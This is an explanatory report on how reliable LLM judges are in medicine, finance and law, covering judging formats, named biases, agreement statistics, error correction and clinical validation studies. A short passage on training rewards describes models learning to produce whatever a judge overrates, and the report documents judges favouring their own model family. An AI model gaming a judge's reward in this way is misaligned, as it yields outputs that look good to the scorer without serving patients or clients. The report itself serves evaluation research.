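# How reliable are LLM judges in medicine, finance and law? Agreement studies, bias audits and validation

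## What an LLM judge is, and where medicine, finance and law use one

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text, such as answers, summaries, letters and essays. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, compare or check a text, usually one written by another model. This practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", began as a way to test chatbots. It is now also used in medicine, finance and law, for example to evaluate hospital discharge summaries, explanations of why certain merchants are risky, and bar exam answers. In this report, "judge" always means the software, and the humans are called experts, examiners or courts.

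Although researchers had tried the idea before, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named it and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six chat models. They then compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human agreed on 85% of votes, while two humans agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

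Those numbers describe general conversation, and none of the eight categories was medicine, finance or law. The paper also acknowledges that it "largely neglects safety". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats the result as support for using a judge to screen outputs in some settings, but not as proof that judges are reliable across all domains, rubrics or levels of risk.

### What goes in and what comes out

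Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the process as a function:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type, criteria, item, reference)

E is the judge, which may be one model, several models or a model working with a person. The type is the format of the judgement. The criteria are the rubric, the written standards the judge scores by. The item is the text to be judged. The optional reference is a model answer or a source document against which the judge can check facts. In medicine, developers may also supply clinical guidelines, drug references or extracts from the patient's record, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The judge's output can include a result, an explanation and feedback. The result is a score, a choice or a label, the explanation gives reasons for it, and the feedback suggests how to improve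 the text. Many judges return only the result and a few lines of explanation.

In practice all of this goes into a prompt, and small choices in it matter. In an early example from the MT-Bench work, Zheng and his co-authors gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also included a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the candidates' answers, it made this mistake in 3 of 20. The model could solve such problems when asked separately, but a wrong answer in the prompt could mislead it.

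The rubric is just as easy to get wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces one criterion, fluency, through several studies that reused the same human-rated news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers gave their judges a scale of 1 to 3, or 1 to 100, or a pair of summaries to choose between, and some did not keep the original definition. They still compared the judges' scores with the old human ratings, as though both measured the same thing.

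### Three formats

In the pointwise format, the judge scores one text against each criterion. In a finance example from Visa's research group, *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models write short rationales for the riskiness of merchant categories, from grocery stores (low risk) to telemarketing and dating services (high risk). The same five models then judged the rationales. The prompt told each judge to act as a payments-risk expert and score five criteria from 0 to 10: accuracy, quality of the rationale, consistency, completeness and practical use. GPT-5.1 gave the rationale by Claude 4.5 Sonnet 9.8 for completeness and 9.0 for accuracy, with a paragraph of comment on each. With Claude's name hidden, the same text got 9.5 and 8.8.

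Grading a bar-exam answer is also a pointwise case, but here an official answer exists. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a question from a mock Thai bar examination, the Bar Council's grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's essay. The judge returned a tier from 1 to 8, a score out of 10 and a written justification in Thai. One candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could claim the price of its refrigerators from a company, but cited only the general rule on changes of director and left out the good-faith exception that the official answer depended on. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave the essay 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6. Three human examiners who read the same four documents gave it 1, 7 and 8, so it is not obvious what score a judge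 should have given.

In the pairwise format, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) used this format for discharge summaries at a German university hospital. Six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each chose between a summary written by a person and one generated by a model, on criteria such as completeness, organisation and clinical utility. The researchers ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

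In the pass-or-fail format, the judge checks only whether a defined fault is present. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives this yes-or-no template: "Is the sentence supported by the article?" At the German hospital, the judges used this format to check letters explaining a tumour board's findings to patients for sections containing clinical errors.

Errors have different consequences in each format, according to Pakull and colleagues. A pointwise error makes a quality estimate too high or too low, which may lead to the choice of an unfit model. A pairwise error selects the wrong candidate. A pass-or-fail error either lets harmful content through or raises a false alarm, and clinicians who meet enough false alarms stop trusting the tool. Results in one format often cannot be converted into another. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a judge may score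 text A at 5 and text B at 4, then choose B when it compares the two directly. A judge may also place A above B and B above C without placing A above C. Evidence that a judge does well in one format is therefore weak evidence that it does well in the others.

### Four named biases

A judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Four such tendencies have names that recur throughout the literature.

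- Position bias is a change of verdict when the order of the candidates is swapped.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer texts regardless of what the extra length contains.
- Self-preference is a judge's habit of scoring its own texts, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants.
- Leniency is a tendency to score above the experts, and its opposite is strictness.

The MT-Bench study tested the first three on 2023 models. When two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating list items in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but the study reached no conclusion on self-preference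 because the data were limited and the differences small.

Self-preference is hard to pin down because its definition depends on what score the text's quality warrants, which someone has to establish. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 graded replies to patients' messages and scored those from a GPT-4-based assistant above those drafted by clinicians. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also scored the assistant's replies higher, and self-preference cannot explain their scores. These two models may favor machine-written prose in general, or the assistant's replies may have been better.

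An LLM judge can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the text. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, argue that a GPT-based judge will give high marks to GPT-written clinical text containing the errors that GPT models systematically miss. This can happen even if the judge has no bias towards text from related models.

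### Why anyone replaces the experts

The main attraction of an LLM judge is that it saves time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes a study in which a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians needed about ten minutes. In another study it covers, three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements drawn from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, which is more than seven minutes of clinician time per statement. If a developer then changed the prompt or swapped the model, clinicians would have to repeat the work on the new outputs.

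Cheaper automatic measures existed long before LLM judges, but they are poor substitutes. The standard ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping words between a text and a reference. Li and colleagues, reviewing 134 healthcare studies, object that this measures similarity of wording and is a poor guide to medical correctness. Genovese and colleagues describe two systems for writing clinical notes that had almost identical scores on the automatic measures, although human reviewers found that one contradicted itself far more often about the patient's age, gender or affected body part.

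Privacy affects which judge a hospital can use more than whether to use one. Pakull and colleagues tested only open-weight models because European data-protection law (the GDPR) restricts sending patients' health information to outside commercial servers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines. However, many studies report results from a leading commercial model, and those results may not apply to the judge a hospital can deploy.

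The savings are also less certain than they appear from the 22-second figure. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too seldom examine their assumptions that judges are cost-effective and scalable. An organisation that plans to rely on a judge must first compare it with experts on its own material, which takes up some of the expert time saved.

### Four uses, sorted by what hangs on the verdict

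For a hospital, bank or law firm, sorting LLM judges by what happens after the verdict is more useful than sorting them by technical function, as surveys usually do.

**Ranking models on a benchmark.** A wrong verdict moves a model up or down the ranking. The best-documented example is from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on 500 unpublished test items drawn from Thai court decisions. Three judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro) grade each answer out of 10 on the Bar Council's rubric, and the leaderboard uses the median grade. The top model scores 7.78. All three judges are older than the newest models they grade, and all three come from companies that also have models in the ranking, so self-preference may affect the results. In medicine, the MedHELM benchmark also ranks models by judges' scores, and hospital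 committees may consult such rankings when choosing a model. The nearest equivalent in finance is the Visa study, in which five models graded one another.

**Serving as a training reward.** A judge's score can be used as a reward during training, so that the model learns to produce outputs the judge scores highly. The model then also learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Genovese and colleagues report that a GPT-4-based judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even where human annotators preferred the human text. Using that judge as a reward would train models away from what the annotators wanted. Li and colleagues' review of 49 healthcare studies found three that used a judge as a reward, none of them past the prototype stage. The finance and law sources read for this report contain no examples.

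**Filtering or flagging live outputs.** In this role the judge checks a model's outputs before they reach the user, so any fault it misses gets through. The pass-or-fail format suits this role best. None of the sources read describes such a filter in use in any of the three fields, although one of those 49 healthcare studies had reached production in some form. Nine of the 49 did something similar, placing a judge inside a larger system of models to assess the other components' outputs and send back corrections. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system, using the categories that physicians had applied to the same exchanges. Such a test is a reasonable step before letting a judge withhold replies.

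**Informing a decision about a patient, client or borrower.** In this use, the verdict helps decide what happens to someone. We found no documented case in medicine, finance or law. In healthcare, the 49-study review found no judge beyond the prototype stage in autonomous decision-making. The Visa rationales concern merchant categories, so no individual merchant was accepted or refused because of a score, and the Thai examination was a mock exam. Nearly all the published evidence therefore comes from uses in which a wrong verdict harmed nobody directly, and it would be a mistake to assume that it applies where a wrong verdict could.

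### Why an error matters more in these fields

Whether a legal answer is right depends on the jurisdiction and the date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. An LLM judge working from today's statute would mark the court's answer wrong and could support that verdict with a citation that looks sound. *NitiBench+* also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that none graded whether an answer relied on the right version of the law.

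In medicine the equivalent is the patient's history. A recommendation that is generally safe may be dangerous for someone with a particular illness, medication or earlier operation, and a judge without the patient's record cannot detect the danger. Li and colleagues found that none of their 49 healthcare studies had assessed whether judges take such context into account. Supplying the record does not fully solve the problem. VeriFact, a system that checks statements about a hospital stay against the patient's record, often labelled clinicians' sentences "Not Supported" because the clinicians had drawn on information that the record did not contain.

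Serious errors are also rare, which makes a bad judge hard to spot. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, which eight clinicians read without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected 9 of the AI-generated summaries, or 3.1%. No LLM judge took part, but one that never rejected anything would have matched the clinicians' decisions on 283 of the 292 AI-generated summaries, about 97%, while missing all 9 that they rejected.

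Finally, people and institutions in all three fields are accountable for their decisions. A clinician signs the discharge summary, a lawyer owes the client a duty of care, and a payments company must answer to regulators for the merchants it accepts. An LLM judge holds no licence and bears no liability, so the person or institution that relies on its verdict is responsible for any mistake in it.

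## How agreement between a judge and experts is measured

Researchers test an LLM judge by giving it texts that experts have also rated and comparing its ratings with theirs. They summarise the comparison with several statistics, and the same judge can look much more reliable on one than on another.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the problem of rare faults

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. For the Dutch discharge summaries, for example, a judge that accepted everything would still reach 97% agreement.

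Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. With two labels, such as pass and fail, Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), where p1 and p2 are the shares of texts that the two raters pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that accepts every discharge summary, Pa and Pe are both 0.97, so kappa is 0.

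Kappa can also be low even when two raters agree on most texts, if nearly all the texts get the same label. In each row of this invented example, a judge and an expert rate 100 texts and agree on 90.

| Both pass | Only judge passes | Only expert passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
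| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the second row, each rater passes 90 of the 100 texts, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 percentage points the raters achieve, and their ten disagreements remove more than half of it. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

The last column shows AC1, an alternative to kappa by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement, Pe, differently. With two labels, Pe is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Pe never exceeds 0.5. It shrinks as one label becomes much more common than the other, so AC1 stays close to percent agreement in those cases.

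That stability also means AC1 can stay high when a judge catches no faults. The judge that accepts every discharge summary has an AC1 of 0.97. In the third row of the table, the judge passed all five texts that the expert failed, and the five it failed were ones the expert had passed, yet its AC1 is 0.89. When faults are rare and the judge's job is to find them, kappa's low value is a better warning, but it is better still to report how many of the faults the judge caught.

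Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered grades, which makes it convenient for expert panels. Like kappa, it drops when most items have the same label.

Papers often label these numbers using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. The scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

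### Why a study of legal search chose AC2

AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered grades. It gives partial credit when two raters are close, so a 3 against a 4 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) recommended AC2 after comparing six LLM judges with human raters at Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. The raters graded retrieved passages from 1 to 4 for relevance to users' legal queries.

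For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the same ratings produced a percent agreement of 56%, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and an AC2 of 0.63 or 0.78, depending on how much credit near misses earned. Pradhan and colleagues preferred AC2 because ratings of AI systems are often heavily skewed. Most answers contain no hallucination, for example, and alpha then understates how far the raters agree. (Their appendix explains AC2's stability by placing a measure of label variety in its denominator, where it would cause the same collapse as in kappa. In Gwet's formula that measure is the chance agreement itself.)

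Skew probably explains only part of the difference between Cohen's kappa (0.35) and AC2 (0.78). Basic Cohen's kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, while alpha, which can give them partial credit, was 0.70. GPT-4o came first on every statistic, so the choice of AC2 did not change which model ranked highest.

Among the lower-ranked judges, the choice of measure did affect the order. Llama 2 70B had a lower alpha than Prometheus 2 8x7B, a model trained specifically for judging (0.32 against 0.43), but a higher Spearman correlation (0.68 against 0.53). Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the items. Llama 2 gave the same grade as the humans 26% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four grades would, so it seems to have ordered the passages fairly well but graded them wrongly. Such a judge might be good enough for tuning a search engine,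 but it could not decide whether a passage meets a fixed standard.

### Scores on a longer scale

When the verdict is a score out of 10, exact matches are rare, so researchers often report the mean absolute error or the intraclass correlation instead. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's score and the expert's, regardless of which is higher. It therefore doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict. It also hides rare large mistakes. A judge that is half a point off on each of ten essays has the same mean absolute error as one that is exact on nine and five points off on the tenth.

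The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions. Suppose an expert gives four essays 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The consistency version ignores the constant two-point gap and equals 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts the gap and equals about 0.45. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic error. If a paper reports only "the intraclass correlation", the figure may come from the consistency version, which hides this error.

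The correlation also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. If all the essays are about equally good, it can be low even when the judge is always within half a point of the expert. The average signed difference, here +2, is also useful because it shows whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than the expert.

### A worked example from Korean fire-safety law

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from South Korean fire-safety regulations. It includes 876 real questions from a government petition portal, with the National Fire Agency's official answers. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", a classification that can require extensive equipment such as sprinklers.

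GPT-4o judged the answers. It received the question, the official answer and a model's answer, and returned 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 otherwise. To check its scoring, two of the paper's authors rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
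| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. Chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74, which is substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

The judge, GPT-4o, rated 62.1% of the answers correct, while the humans rated 72.0% correct. The judge's estimate is ten points too low because it rejected about twelve correct answers for every incorrect one it accepted. Percent agreement and kappa do not show this imbalance. GPT-4o was stricter than the humans even though it was grading its own answers, where self-preference might have been expected.

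Two further numbers describe the judge's errors. Taking "correct" as the positive outcome:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted: 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85.
- Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejected: 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968.

The rate a judge reports is a mixture of the correct answers it accepts and the incorrect answers it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

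Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 0.720, which must match the humans' figure because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same answers. The formula is useful when the judge scores answers that nobody has checked. For instance, the judge marked 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct when GPT-4o had the relevant legal documents, and 24.5% when it had none. If the error rates were the same in both conditions, the corrected figures would be 68.2% and 26.0%, and the estimated benefit of the documents would rise from 34 to 42 percentage points.

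The humans' 72.0% is open to question because the two raters were not specialists in fire-safety law. Specialists might have judged some of the answers differently. The raters worked from the official answers and the relevant legal documents, which Chae and colleagues argue was enough for reliable ratings, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). The example therefore shows how well GPT-4o matched two careful non-specialists who had the official answers.

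### How certain a corrected estimate is

The size and direction of the bias depend on the accuracy of the system under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge generally overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The bias changes direction at a true accuracy of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the fire-safety judge this is about 18%, so it would underrate any system that answers a larger share of questions correctly. A judge with different error rates might overrate most of the systems it evaluates.

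Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of texts the judge has scored and from the limited number of human ratings used to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. Scoring more texts reduces only the first source of uncertainty. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

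Since the correction needs human ratings, a developer could simply average those ratings and not use the judge. Suppose humans had rated 200 of the fire-safety answers, with the results in the table above, and the judge had then scored an unlimited number of new ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5.4 points. The margin for the 200 human ratings alone would be 6.2 points, so the judge would reduce it by only about 0.8 points. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested did better than the human ratings alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better than human ratings alone.

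Having too few labels of one type can make the correction meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. Only three of the human-checked film titles were missing from the film catalogue, so specificity was estimated from three cases. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge that missed most faults in transaction agents, similarly warns that a near-zero fault rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate.

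### When the error rates change

The correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new texts as on the ones humans rated. A change in the share of correct answers does not by itself cause bias.

A judge's error rates are likely to differ between systems. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrongly rejected answers mostly when the official answer was short and the answer being judged was more detailed, so a system that writes longer answers would trigger this error more often. Suppose two systems are both correct 72% of the time, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which writes longer answers. The judge would give the second system a score of 51.3%, and a correction that assumed a sensitivity of 0.85 would raise it only to 58.8%, about 13 points below the first system's corrected score.

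Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found worse cases in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known right answers. In biology, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. The correction made the error much larger, and the interval excluded Gemma's true lead.

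The cause is visible in Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A judge validated on one system or subject can therefore fail on another. For example, a hospital that checked its judge on cardiology letters could not assume the same error rates for oncology.

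One remedy is to have humans rate some answers from every system. PPI++, an extension of "prediction-powered inference", starts from the average human rating of the system in question and uses the judge's scores only to refine it. When the judge is poor, the estimate relies on the human ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods and, by Fiedler's account, found PPI++ more precise than the 1978 formula. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of the method also becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the human-rated answers and the new ones. Rating a random sample of each system's own answers avoids both problems but takes more expert time.

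Researchers are beginning to report corrected estimates properly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, and calculated intervals that reflected the uncertainty in both. They listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. Fiedler recommends that every such paper report the sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and state whether the human ratings came from the same system.

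### Experts as the yardstick

Agreement between a judge and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.5 between judge and expert is poor if two experts reach 0.9, but about as good as can be expected if they reach 0.5. In the fire-safety study, the judge's agreement with the two humans was 0.74, lower than the 0.88 between the humans themselves.

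A judge's agreement with experts must be measured in the same way as the experts' agreement with each other. Researchers often compare the judge with the experts' average or majority verdict, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare the experts with each other individually. This favours the judge. For the Thai bar essay that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, a judge's score of 5.5 is within 0.2 of their average but at least 1.5 points from each examiner's mark.

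In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this standard into a formal test. If three clinicians and a judge have labelled the same letters, for example, the test works as follows.

1. Leave out one clinician. For each letter, measure how well the judge's label matches those of the other two, and how well the omitted clinician's label does.
2. Count the share of letters on which the judge matches at least as well as the omitted clinician, and the share on which the clinician matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
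3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly above the clinician's share minus an allowance, written ε.
4. Repeat this for each clinician, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance, ε, rises with the cost of human work, so Calderon and colleagues set it highest for experts, at 0.2. A judge can therefore pass while trailing the clinicians by almost 20 percentage points. That may be acceptable for labelling research data, but it is hard to justify where a wrong label could harm a patient. Anyone who reports that a judge passed should also report ε.

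The results show that ordinary statistics such as correlation can miss large differences between models. When scoring images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o had similar correlations with the human raters (0.73 and 0.67), but Gemini won against all six raters and GPT-4o against none. All the models tested on the lesions passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. On MT-Bench, the benchmark that made LLM judges popular, none of the six models passed with a plain prompt.

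The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which busy specialists often cannot do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about as high as before. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with tasks ranging from detecting irony to labelling images. The judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among the humans was 0.90, and it fell to 0.61 when even the best judge replaced one of them.

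Passing the test means little when the humans barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where that agreement is at least 0.2.

### Reliability, validity and severity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. If a judge scored a set of essays ten times and no essay's score changed, the judge would be perfectly reliable, even if every score was two points too high.

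Agreement with experts is evidence of validity only if the experts' own ratings are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the validity of human ratings is often doubtful because studies define their criteria vaguely and raters interpret them differently. They also cite evidence that unclear, subjective tasks can make a judge's correlation with humans look better than it is.

None of these statistics can detect an error that the experts and the judge all share. If three lawyers and an LLM judge all rely on a provision that parliament has since repealed, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong. The alternative annotator test cannot help, because a judge scores highest on it by always giving the majority's label. If one lawyer notices the repeal and two do not, a judge that agrees with that lawyer only ties with each of the three. A judge that repeats the majority's mistake ties with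 the two who made it and beats the lawyer who was right. Detecting such errors requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the current text of the statute or a patient's later medical record.

Agreement statistics also don't measure how serious a mistake is. Even AC2, which gives partial credit, weights errors by their distance on the grading scale, not by the harm they could do. In the fire-safety study, someone has to spend time checking a wrongly rejected answer, but a wrongly accepted one could leave a building without legally required equipment. The judge accepted about 3% of incorrect answers (0.9 of every 28). Deciding whether that rate is tolerable requires reading the wrongly accepted answers to see what they got wrong.

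## Studies comparing judges with clinicians

LLM judges agree closely with clinicians on narrow tasks, such as checking a summary against a patient's record. Results are mixed on open clinical questions. Some judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, though that agreement can be low. In one large 2026 study, three leading models ranked medical AI systems quite differently from specialists.

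### Narrow tasks

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used an LLM judge to mark diagnoses from humans and from an AI agent called MIRA. The judge had to decide whether two diagnoses meant the same thing, which is a very narrow task for a judge. A physician who did not know the source of each diagnosis checked 200 cases and agreed with the judge on 193 (96.5%). Most of the disagreements were about detail, such as whether "pneumonia" matches "possible lung infection or tumor progression".

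A check by only one physician cannot show how often two physicians would have disagreed on the same cases. Some checks are much smaller. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians reviewed a judge's scoring of nine answers. A judge that made no mistakes on nine answers could still have a true error rate as high as 28% (the 95% upper limit).

Scoring a whole summary is harder, but the patient's notes still determine what a correct summary can contain. Croxford and colleagues (2025) used the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), a validated rubric with nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Their best judge was o3-mini. According to Genovese and colleagues, its intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between its scores and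 theirs was zero. The judge was therefore not typically more lenient or strict than the clinicians, though a median of zero does not rule out occasional large errors. Replacing a human rater with the judge did not significantly change the instrument's reliability.

Fact-checking divides a text into smaller questions. VeriFact, for instance, checks an account of a hospital stay one statement at a time, which leaves little need to judge quality. Grolleau and colleagues (2025) used a jury of models to check the facts in clinical summaries. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of about 0.81 between the jury and a panel of physicians, statistically no worse than a single human evaluator's.

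*Development and Clinical Validation* is the most detailed of these studies. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with an AI assistant about preparing for and recovering from their operations. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope. They then checked whether answers to in-scope questions were accurate, complete and safe, and whether the assistant had properly declined or redirected the others.

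The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same steps. Its prompt included definitions, worked examples, rules for borderline cases and approved clinical guidance. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged for the real exchanges. The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.852). Reduced to correct and incorrect responses, the results were:

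| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

The judge missed 35 of the 357 incorrect responses (9.8%). If physicians had read only the responses it flagged, they would have read 372 instead of 1,285, or 71% fewer, but they would not have caught those 35 errors.

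Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 35 responses told patients, but the researchers did not report reviewing them. They did review the 50 correct responses that the judge had rejected, although the 35 misses matter more for safety. The judge had rejected half of the 50 as incomplete or not specific enough, and another ten for giving generic or overcautious emergency advice.

The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have had the same knowledge gaps. The physicians worked independently of both, so the 9.8% already includes any shared errors they recognised. However, the miss rate could differ for an assistant built on another model.

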